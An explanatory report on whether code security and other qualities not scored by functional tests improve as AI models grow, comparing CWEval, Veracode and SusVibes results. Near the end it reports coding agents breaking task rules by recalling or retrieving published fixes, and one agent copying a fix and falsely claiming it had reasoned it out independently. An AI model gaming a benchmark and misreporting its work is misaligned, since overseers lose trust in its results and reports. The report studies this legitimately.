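# Qualities That Functional Tests Do Not Reward, and Whether Scale Improves Them in AI Models

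## What does a functional test reward, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Developers and customers rely largely on functional tests, developers to train these models and customers to choose among them. A functional test automatically checks that an output does what someone asked for on a few chosen inputs. For example, a test might check that a sorting program returns a given list in order, or that an answer to a mathematics problem matches the answer key. How the program sorts the list does not affect whether it passes.

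Users also want code that resists attack, code that a colleague can still change next year, and a model that admits when it is unsure. An unrewarded quality is a desirable property of an output that does not affect the output's score in training. One hypothesis is that unrewarded qualities stay flat as models get larger and newer models replace older ones. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing what is scored in training and defining "flat" carefully.

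### How a model is made

A small programming task will serve as an example: write a Python function that records a user's message in a log file, along with the time. One way to do it is to write this line to the file:

`f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`

The line of code puts the time in brackets and pastes the message after it. It comes from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, in which Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected code from 32 models and found the same construction across model families.

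In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a new network to predict the next token in a text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining on web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and pretraining uses most of the computing power. The model is scored on how much probability it gave to the token that came next. If code in the training text pastes raw messages into logs, the model scores better by predicting that the code will do so.

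The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token score. What the model learns now depends on who chose the responses, and how. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For one large set of Python problems, they had another model write up to 16 responses per problem, then filtered the responses for correctness with test cases that a third model had written. So they were already using functional tests to select examples before any stage that rewards the model for passing such tests.

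In the third stage the model learns from preferences. In the older method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. This stage can reward security, since a careful reviewer could notice that one logging function cleans the message first and prefer it, but often nobody checks for such differences. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion, relying on the larger model being better overall.

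The last stage is reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists passing unit tests, which are small functional tests of one piece of code, among the common rewards for code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short teaching example of such a reward. The reward function copies the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise.

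Ettinger and colleagues tried both that all-or-nothing rule for code and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In mathematics, their verifier returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so another language model grades the response between 0 and 1. The developers of *K2-Horizon* trained one of their five specialist models on following instructions and on abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Whether a quality goes unrewarded therefore depends on the training recipe, and developers seldom publish theirs in full.

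### The log entry that nobody sent

An ordinary test suite for the logging function might send the message "hello" and check that the file has gained a line ending in "Received: hello". It might go on to try an empty message, a very long one and one with accented letters. The line above passes all of these. Now suppose that an attacker sends a message with a newline character in the middle, followed by text in the log's own format. The file then contains this:

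```
[2026-12-05 09:13] Received: hello
[2026-12-05 09:14] Received: payment approved
```

There was only one message, so the second entry is forged, but someone reading the file can't tell. This weakness is called log injection, and it is listed as *CWE-117* in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered software weakness types. *CWE-117* says that forged entries can cover an attacker's tracks or implicate someone else. OpenSSF, which publishes secure-coding guidance, gives the example of a login form where entering a made-up username containing a newline makes the log show a failed login by "administrator" that never happened.

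A short repair is to remove newlines from the message, or escape them (write them as visible symbols), before the function writes to the file. The original and repaired functions both score 1 on the ordinary suite, so the reward does not favour either. A suite could even favour the unsafe original if one of its tests sends a two-line message and checks that it appears unaltered in the file.

Thin test suites are a real problem because a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so training keeps rewarding the same mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares MBPP, a set of Python problems with three tests each, with an extended version that has roughly a hundred. But the logging function would still get a perfect score on a hundred more ordinary messages. Catching its flaw takes a security test that sends a message containing a newline and checks that the log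 gains exactly one entry.

Functional tests miss maintainability, the ease with which people can later change a program, for a different reason. Suppose the model pastes its logging line into thirty places when it could have written one function and called it thirty times. The two programs behave identically, so no functional test can distinguish them. The difference shows up when somebody later wants to add the user's name to every log entry and has to make thirty edits.

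The scoring rule of a functional test can discourage honesty about uncertainty. Under the mathematics verifier in Olmo 3, "I don't know" doesn't match the reference answer, so it earns 0, the same as a wrong guess. Because a guess is sometimes right, guessing scores higher on average. The rule also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model gives it with 60% confidence or complete certainty.

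### Testing for security as well

An oracle is the procedure that determines whether an output passes. A functional oracle checks behaviour, and a security oracle checks resistance to an attack. Researchers build security oracles in two ways, and each misses different vulnerabilities.

A static oracle scans code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns, such as a path that carries outside input into a log unchanged. It can find only the patterns it has rules for. OpenSSF's table of tools for log injection lists a rule for the analyser CodeQL but none for the Python checker Bandit, so a clean Bandit report is no evidence that code is free of log injection. Static tools can also miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a study of code from the assistant GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading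 the same samples found it in 73.84%. Static tools also raise false alarms over code that merely resembles a vulnerable pattern. They do not check whether the code works, so they report no problems in a function that does nothing.

A dynamic oracle runs the program on an attack input and checks what happens. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues used dynamic oracles in *Smarter, but Not Safer* because a failed test confirms a vulnerability rather than warning of a theoretical one. But a dynamic oracle covers only the attacks its designers thought of. If it sends one kind of line break, a function that filters only that kind will pass. "Secure" in such studies therefore means "passed the security test", just as "working" means "passed the functional test".

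Both teams use CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks in five languages that covers 31 types of weakness. Every task has a functional oracle and a dynamic security oracle, and the prompts that the teams used do not ask for secure code. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, researchers take *n* attempts at each task. If *p* of them work, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts drawn from the *n* works is

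$$1-\binom{n-p}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance of drawing *k* failures in a row. The average over all tasks is func@k. Replacing *p* with *b*, the number of attempts that both work and pass the security test, gives func-sec@k. Cannavale and colleagues added two measures. The functionality-security gap is func@k minus func-sec@k. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working outputs that are insecure, (*p* − *b*)/*p*, with *p* and *b* added up over the tasks in question.

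Suppose four out of ten attempts at a task work, and one of those four is also secure. With one attempt allowed, func@1 is 40% and func-sec@1 is 10%, a gap of 30 points. With five allowed, func@5 is about 98% and func-sec@5 is 50%, a gap of 48 points. A gap quoted without its *k* is therefore hard to interpret. The conditional vulnerability rate is 75% in both cases because it does not depend on *k*.

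### Three meanings of "flat"

Suppose an old model writes working code on 50% of attempts, and 40% of that working code is insecure. A new model writes working code on 95% of attempts. The claim that security has stayed flat could mean three different things, shown below with invented figures for single attempts.

| | Working | Working and secure | Gap | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
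| Old model | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 40% |
| New model, conditional rate flat | 95% | 57% | 38 points | 40% |
| New model, gap flat | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 21% |
| New model, secure output flat | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 68% |

In the second row, the model produces nearly twice as much secure code, but the gap has also nearly doubled, and a working program is exactly as likely to be insecure as before. Security has therefore improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on the measure. For single attempts, the gap equals the working share multiplied by the conditional rate, so it grows whenever more code works and that rate doesn't change.

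The conditional rate is probably the most informative of the three for the hypothesis about unrewarded qualities, because it measures whether working code has become safer. But a better model solves harder tasks, which may carry different risks, so the rate can shift or hold steady because the mix of working programs has changed.

Real models show the same ambiguity. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured a rise in func@1 from 0.69 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.94 for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Func-sec@1 rose by about as much, so the gap between the two scores barely narrowed, ending at 0.28. Yet their figures imply that the insecure share of working code fell from roughly 45% to 30%.

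### What "scale" refers to

"Scale" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computing power used for training, or the amount of reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A newer release may differ from an older one in more than scale, because its maker may have changed the training method as well as all four of these.

The three large models from Alibaba's Qwen family that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested differ in more than size. The first is a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, the second is a coding specialist with 480 billion that does not reason before answering, and the third is a reasoning model with 397 billion. If the security of the code changes from one version to the next, nobody can say which difference caused it. This hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to upgrade, and the study treats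 such differences as part of how vendors develop their models, but it matters a good deal for any claim about the effect of size. The gap at fifty attempts narrowed significantly between DeepSeek V3 and V3.2, which have the same number of parameters, so something other than size caused that change.

Cannavale and colleagues control more variables. They choose Claude models from a single price tier, turn reasoning off in GPT-5.2, and use three Llama models with 70 billion parameters each. Training data, method and computing power still vary between releases.

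Some comparisons are better controlled. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, which comes close to isolating size, though a bigger network also uses more computing power per token. The developers then adapted the post-training recipe to each size, so that stage is not controlled. Olmo 3 allows a comparison in which the amount of training varies while size stays fixed. Ettinger and colleagues released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The coding scores in their main results for the longer run come from HumanEvalPlus, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, all of which are functional tests.

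## Does generated code become more secure as models grow and improve?

Researchers can test this by asking many models for the same short functions, without mentioning security, and checking the code they return. Early studies of GitHub Copilot, cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, found that about 40% of its programs were vulnerable, but a single round of testing can't show a trend. Repeated tests provide better evidence. The security company Veracode has run the same test on new models since July 2025, using a static oracle. Two academic teams have tested successive versions of model families on the CWEval tasks, where the oracle runs an actual attack.

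### Veracode's 80 tasks

Each of Veracode's tasks is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing code should do. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. The weaknesses are log injection; SQL injection, where outside input becomes part of a database command; cross-site scripting, where outside input runs as code in a web page; and weak cryptographic algorithms. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), every task has at least one secure and one insecure solution. The company compiles the completed function and runs its own static analyser on it. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model chose a secure solution.

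Veracode (2025) found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases in its first report, in July 2025, a pass rate of 55%. The pass rate was 55% again in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in its July 2026 report. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced an average pass rate of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since 2025. The table also gives results by weakness, taken from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* for July 2025 and from Vonk's (2026) blog post *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* for October 2026.

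| Snapshot | Average pass rate | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% |

Veracode's results call for some caution because the company sells code scanners and repair tools, and its press release for the July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), ends by recommending them. The company also changed the set of models it tested, from 11 in July to 18 in October, so part of the six-point rise may come from its choice of models.

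The best score has risen less than the average. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. That month's press release compared this with a previous high of 68%, although Veracode had reported 72% a year earlier. One percentage point is less than one task out of 80, so the top scores in October 2025 and October 2026 are practically equal. The average rose because more models now score well.

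The results by weakness also do not match the overall pass rate. Each of the four weaknesses has the same number of tasks, so their pass rates should average out to the overall rate. Vonk noticed that October's four pass rates average 50.4%, not 62%, and could not find the reason. July has the same discrepancy, with the 11 leaderboard scores averaging 56.3% and the four weaknesses averaging about 49%.

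The headline probably covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns cover every model since the series began. July's comparison supports this, because coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no mixture of the two groups can average 56%.

If so, the breakdowns understate recent change, because adding 18 models to a large archive barely changes its average. In spring Veracode put its total at over 150 models. If the old total was 150, the 18 new models would have scored about 40% on cross-site scripting, 14% on log injection and a little over 90% on the other two weaknesses, for an average of about 60%, close to the published 62%. This estimate is rough because the calculation magnifies rounding errors, but results for individual models are consistent with it. *Veracode's GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model*, a follow-up from August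 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60%, and that log injection remained a pronounced weakness. So new models have probably improved a good deal on cross-site scripting but hardly at all on log injection.

The same follow-up used a small test. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate in Python was 15 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but there are only 20 Python tasks, so the difference is three tasks. Over the whole test, Sol's pass rate was two points higher.

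Veracode has weaker evidence on model size than on newer releases. In July 2026, models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, while both those with 20 to 100 billion and smaller ones averaged 51%. In October, Vonk reports, large models averaged 55% and small ones still 51%. These averages probably mix old and new models. According to the July report, small models had started lowest and improved fastest, so a comparison within one year could look different from the pooled one. OpenAI and Google also do not disclose the sizes of their models. In any case, a size effect of two to four points is small compared with the 18 points between first and last place in July.

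Like other static tools, Veracode's analyser would pass code that leaves out the dangerous operation. The company inspected a small subset by hand and found this extremely rare, but a change in its figures could still reflect a change in how often the code works rather than a change in security.

### Two studies that run the attack

CWEval tests both the functionality and the security of generated code. Cannavale and colleagues used it to test four versions from each of three model families: OpenAI's GPT (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5 to 4.5) and Meta's Llama (Llama 3 to Llama 4 Scout). Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 14,280 programs. Even the earliest versions were good at writing working code. Llama 3, for example, had an 86.5% chance of producing a working program within ten attempts (func@10). In the last version tested, the functionality-security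 gap was 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama.

To test for a trend, the researchers fitted a statistical model that compares each version with the first in its family on the same tasks. The gap was 4.7 points narrower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 Turbo, 14.4 points narrower for GPT-4.1 and 21.6 points narrower for GPT-5.2. For the three later Claude versions, it was 4.4, 5.9 and 12.9 points narrower than for the first. No later Llama version differed significantly from Llama 3.

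Over the whole series, the GPT gap fell from roughly 32 points to 10, which is hard to call marginal. Cannavale and colleagues called the gains of GPT and Claude marginal in practice, but the coefficient they quoted, about −0.05, describes the first upgrade in each family. Their conclusion that models had become smarter but not safer is fair only for Llama.

Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 100 attempts at each task and 380,800 programs in total. They tested seven model families, two proprietary (Google and OpenAI) and five open-weight, which anyone can download. They included three successive flagships from each family and, from some, compact models that are smaller or cheaper. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first, but no family closed the gap between working code and code that was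 also secure. For single attempts, that gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The next table shows how much each family's gap has changed since its first flagship, in percentage points. A minus sign means the gap narrowed. An asterisk marks a change so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time if the true gap had stayed the same.

| Family | Middle flagship, one attempt | Newest flagship, one attempt | Middle flagship, 50 attempts | Newest flagship, 50 attempts |
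|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −6.5* | −2.7 | −11.4* | −10.7* |
| OpenAI | −20.5* | −17.5* | −18.1* | −14.8* |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0* | +7.4* | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4* | −11.4* | −16.0* |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6* | +4.2* | −7.7* |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7* | +3.6* | not significant |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6* | −0.2 | −8.5* |

The gap at 50 attempts is roughly the share of tasks that a model can solve but cannot solve securely even once in 50 tries. It widened at the middle version of the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, so anyone who upgraded to that version got a model that could no longer solve some tasks securely in any of 50 tries. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol brought no further gain.

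The evidence of improvement is stronger for some model families than for others. OpenAI and DeepSeek narrowed the gap substantially on both measures. For Qwen and Moonshot, the change was statistically significant only for single attempts, where the gap shrank by 5 points or less. Among 28 comparisons, one or two would reach the 5% threshold by chance. It is safer to say that most families clearly improved than that all did.

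The two studies agree well where they overlap. Cannavale and colleagues found that GPT's gap for single attempts fell from 36 points to 14, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that it fell from 30 to 13, though the two teams started and ended with different versions. The studies disagree about open-weight models. The earlier study, which included only Llama as an open-weight family, concluded that proprietary models improve while open ones stagnate. That contrast disappears when five other open-weight families are included. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is also about as wide as Llama 4 Scout's, which was 29.6 points for single attempts.

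Both teams used public tasks that are older than most of the models, so some models may have been trained on the tasks or even the secure reference solutions. That could exaggerate the improvement, but it would not explain why some weaknesses persist or return.

### Google's gap is flat, but its working code is safer

Google's flagships look like the best case for the claim that security has stalled, since their gap for single attempts did not narrow significantly between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet their conditional vulnerability rate fell. The newest gap is 0.28, and adding back the change of 0.027 puts the first at about 0.307. Dividing each gap by the model's func@1 gives the rate, for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the left and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the right:

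$$\frac{0.307}{0.69}\approx 0.445 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.28}{0.94}\approx 0.298$$

If the rate had stayed at its old level, the gap would have grown to about 0.42. The share of all attempts that produced working, secure code rose from about 38% to 66%.

Part of the fall could come from a change in the mix of working programs. If all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's extra working programs were secure, the rate would drop to about 33% without any improvement on the rest. That assumption is extreme, and the results by weakness are evidence against it, since Google's flagships became much safer on cross-site scripting. Still, the calculation doesn't show how much safer the newer model is on a task that both can solve. It also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons before answering and Gemini 1.5 Pro does not.

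### Large and small models of the same generation

Comparing a flagship model with a compact model from the same family comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of parameters. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 such comparisons, counting results for one attempt and for 50 attempts separately. The gaps did not differ significantly in 13 comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

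Two DeepSeek models allow a fairly clean comparison of size. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4 Flash, with 284 billion, together, and neither reasons before answering in this study. V4 Pro writes working code slightly more often than V4 Flash, and it is also safer, with a gap for single attempts that is 5.9 points narrower.

The larger Qwen model no longer has such an advantage. In the first Qwen generation, the small model's gap was 9.8 points wider than the large model's at 50 attempts. In Qwen 3.5, the gaps of the 397-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions differ by half a point.

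Gemini 3.7 Flash even has a gap 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though both produce working, secure code at the same rate. By those figures, about 26% of Flash's working code is insecure, compared with 30% of Pro's. But Google released Flash six months later, so the difference may reflect newer training more than size.

However, models with the same gap do not always write equally safe code. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash has 30 billion parameters, and its gap is about the same as that of the 355-billion-parameter GLM 4.7. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe the smaller model as weaker overall but not less secure in particular. Yet it writes less working code, so a larger share of its working code is insecure. Comparing models by gap alone therefore makes weak models look more secure than they are, and size may help somewhat more than the 22 comparisons suggest.

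### Which weaknesses remain

The averages combine weaknesses that have become more common with others that have become less common. The table below shows how the insecure share of working code changed for eight of the weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Change from the first versions to the newest |
|---|---|---|
| Log injection (CWE-117) | A newline in the input forges a log entry | None: nearly all working code is insecure in every family |
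| HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) | Line breaks in the input let an attacker alter a web server's reply | None, except for some improvement at OpenAI |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | The input makes a server contact an address of the attacker's choosing | Safer in every family |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | The input runs as code in a web page | Solved by OpenAI's flagship; much safer for Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax; still at the maximum for Qwen; worse for Moonshot |
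| Path traversal (CWE-22) | The input reaches files outside the intended folder | Much safer for the flagships of OpenAI and DeepSeek; at least half insecure for all other newest models |
| Faulty signature checks (CWE-347) | The program trusts data without properly checking who signed it | Safer for OpenAI and Google; no comparable gain for open-weight families |
| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | Crafted input ties up the computer | Worse for the flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek |
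| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | The program reads memory beyond the end of its data | Worse for OpenAI |

Some of the regressions have a visible cause. In one resource-exhaustion task, code from older models searched for the user's text literally. Code from the newest flagship models treats that text as a regular expression, a pattern written in a compact notation. The new code is more general and would still pass a functional test, but it lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an enormous time to match.

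Cannavale and colleagues explain the out-of-bounds reads similarly. They found that newer models attempt more sophisticated memory handling in C and C++ and make mistakes that the older, plainer code avoided. Claude's failure rate on this weakness rose from 0% in version 3.7 to 100% in version 4. This jump doesn't show a general collapse in memory safety, because CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of the weaknesses it tests, so a single change in how a model writes code can move a rate from 0% to 100%.

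The programming language matters as much as the model for some weaknesses. Pooling all 32 models, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that faulty signature checks affected 73% of working code in Go, 71% in C and only 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will check a signature, so nearly every Python program names one. But 80% of working Python programs loaded data unsafely, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had imported. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none did. The same models wrote all of this code, so these differences come from the libraries and prompts.

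In most model families, the security of generated code improves least in C. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never leaves a cross-site scripting hole in Go or Python, where a single library call neutralises the input. In C the model has to write the neutralising function itself, and all of its working C programs for this weakness were insecure. Veracode's tests do not include C, but they show a similar lag in Java, which had a pass rate of 30% in July 2026, against 57% to 63% for the other three languages. However, Java was also the only language with a clear upward trend.

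### Does log injection belong in the count?

Log injection is the most consistent failure in all of these tests, so it matters whether they score it fairly. A developer could reasonably object that the logging library should clean log entries. If so, a function that passes on a raw message is acceptable, and counting it as insecure makes models look worse than they are.

The objection applies poorly to CWEval. In the Python samples that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected, the function builds the log entry and writes it to the log itself, so no later step can clean the message. Some of the code that Cannavale and colleagues inspected calls a logger, but their oracle ran the attack and the forged entries got through. The objection has more force against Veracode, whose analyser examines one function without the application around it. A company that stores log entries as JSON, which writes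 a newline as two visible characters, would be safe from this attack even if the function did not clean the message.

Scores are higher when log injection is excluded, but they rise over time either way. In Veracode's breakdowns, the average over all four weaknesses rose from 48% in July 2025 to 50% in October 2026. Without log injection, it rose from 60% to 63%. A quarter of Veracode's tasks test for log injection, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 75%, only slightly above the leaders' 73%.

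The effect is smaller in CWEval. If the benchmark has one log-injection task for each of its five main languages, leaving those tasks out would reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's gap from 13 points to about 9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 28 to about 25. The differences between versions would stay almost the same, because old and new models both fail these tasks.

Veracode also defends the models by arguing that a model that sees a single function can't tell whether a variable holds text from a user, so it can't know what needs cleaning. The company regards this as a limit of current architectures. That may explain some failures, but a model could clean every message before logging it. The similar failure in HTTP headers also suggests a habit more than an inability. GPT-5 removed the dangerous line breaks in more than half of its working programs for that weakness without being told to, and GPT-5.6 Sol did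 so less often.

For single functions, security has stayed flat on log injection and, outside OpenAI's models, on HTTP response splitting. It has improved in all model families on server-side request forgery, and in some families on cross-site scripting and path traversal. Resource exhaustion and memory errors have become more common in several of the newest models. Ordinary functional tests do not check for any of these weaknesses, yet their trends differ, so the lack of a reward cannot by itself determine whether a quality stays flat.

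## Do coding agents that work in whole projects write safer code?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open a project's files, run commands and revise its work over many steps. Developers call the software that supplies these tools a harness, and widely used ones include Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent writing a logging function can look up how the rest of the project cleans its log messages, or test the function on a message containing a newline and check what it writes to the log file. A model that only completes one function can do neither, so agents might write safer code.

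### Features that a programmer once got wrong

The main test of whether coding agents write safer code when they work in whole projects is SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026). "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and accepting an agent's code with little review. Each task starts from a real security fix in an open-source Python project. One task concerns the function that checks a password at login in Django, a framework for building websites.

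The researchers went back to the version of Django just before the function was fixed. One agent deleted the function, and a second wrote a feature request for the missing code, under instructions not to mention security. A third agent checked each line of the secure version against the request. If the secure version contained anything the request did not call for, the process started again with a larger deletion.

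The agent receives the project with the hole and the feature request. Zhao and colleagues then test its solution with the project's existing functional tests and the security tests that the developers added with the fix. Before accepting a task, they ran both sets of tests on three versions of the project. The version with the hole had to fail both sets, the flawed original had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass everything.

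About 20,000 recorded fixes yielded 200 tasks in this way. People then checked that the security tests would not reject a safe solution just because it differed from the official one, which left 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. The solutions average 175 lines, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 settings, combining three harnesses with four models. The harness SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of the tasks and were both working and secure on 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. The prompt included a general reminder to consider security. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with working and secure solutions only to 15.1%.

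In the Django task, this agent wrote a function that passes the functional tests because it gives the right answer for every password. But checking a password is slow by design, and the secure version spends that time even when an account has no usable password. The agent's version returns immediately in that case, so an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist.

Agents' working solutions were also less likely to be secure when the work was spread over several files. Of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions, 20 of 87 were secure when the official solution changed a single file, compared with two of 19 when it changed more than one.

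The newer Gemini release did not clearly write safer code. Gemini 3 Pro solved at least about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the harness. But on the tasks that all four models solved, 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the models on the same tasks prevents differences in task mix from skewing the result, but it leaves at most 37 tasks per harness, so the difference is about three tasks at most.

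These results look far worse than those for single functions. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap between working and secure code is 13 points on CWEval and 47.5 points on SusVibes tasks under Codex. But the SusVibes tasks are longer, and each was included because a human programmer once wrote the feature insecurely, so the larger gap doesn't mean that working as an agent makes a model's code less secure.

Because of how its tasks were chosen, the benchmark also has no fair human baseline. The original programmers score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code by construction, and nobody knows how often other competent programmers would avoid the flaw given the same request. The 79% figure also doesn't estimate how much agent-written code is vulnerable in general, since most features are not ones that a programmer has already implemented insecurely. Zhao and colleagues therefore overreach when they write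 that people who accept working solutions will leave vulnerabilities in the project around 80% of the time. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models.

### The same tasks through 2026

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has been running SusVibes tasks on new models since February 2026 and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes 200 tasks from 108 projects, and each pairing of a harness and a model attempts every task once. The company leaves some unreasonably strict tasks out of the scores. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, counts 156 working solutions for a model with a functional score of 87.2%, which implies 179 scored tasks.

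The early results showed a sudden advance. In April, Haynes (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* that Opus 4.7 under Cursor had produced working code on 91.1% of tasks and secure, working code on 22.9%. A month earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored 84.4% and 7.8% under the same harness. The gap between the two measures therefore narrowed from 77 points to 68. Haynes also said that the gap was narrowing, but supported this by comparing Opus 4.7's 68 points with a median of 45 for earlier pairings, which shows a wider gap.

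Endor Labs later revised these figures. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, re-examined the solutions in June and confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had broken the prompt's rules by obtaining the published fix instead of working out its own. In 137 of them, the model had recalled the fix from its training data. For a project called Plone, an agent reproduced comments from the official fix about which file types to show "inline", although the task didn't mention them. Other agents looked for the fix in a project's version history or on the web.

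In six cases the answer was already in the workspace. Opus 4.8, working on the Mako library, found an installed copy of the fixed version in a test folder and copied it character for character, including a comment with the number of the original bug report. It wrote that the installed copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", but Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the record of its work.

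The scoring had errors too. The old method counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed, so a solution could pass as secure after failing the security test, or the reverse. After the corrections, Opus 4.7 under Cursor dropped to 79.9% working and 18.4% secure, while GPT-5.4 under Codex rose from 17.3% to 21.8% secure. GPT-5.4 under Codex was therefore the first pairing above 20% secure, in March. The best by the end of April was GPT-5.5 under Cursor, with 84.9% working and 24.0% secure.

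The table below gives the latest published figures for two harnesses, ordered by test date from February to November 2026. Disqualified solutions count as failures in both scores.

| Harness and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Disqualified solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% | 28 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% | 11 |
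| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% | 24 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% | 28 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% | 40 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 38 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% | 17 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% | 63 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% | 2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% | 3 |
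| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41% | 0 |

Under Claude Code, the secure score rose by 28 points between February and September, and the functional score rose by 18. Under Codex, the secure score hardly changed from March to July, then rose by 14 points with GPT-6 Astra. Over the whole Codex series, the secure score rose by 12 points and the functional score by 19, so the gap widened from 41 points to 48 even though working code became somewhat safer. On these tasks, security improved in both model families in 2026, but it improved faster than functionality only under Claude Code.

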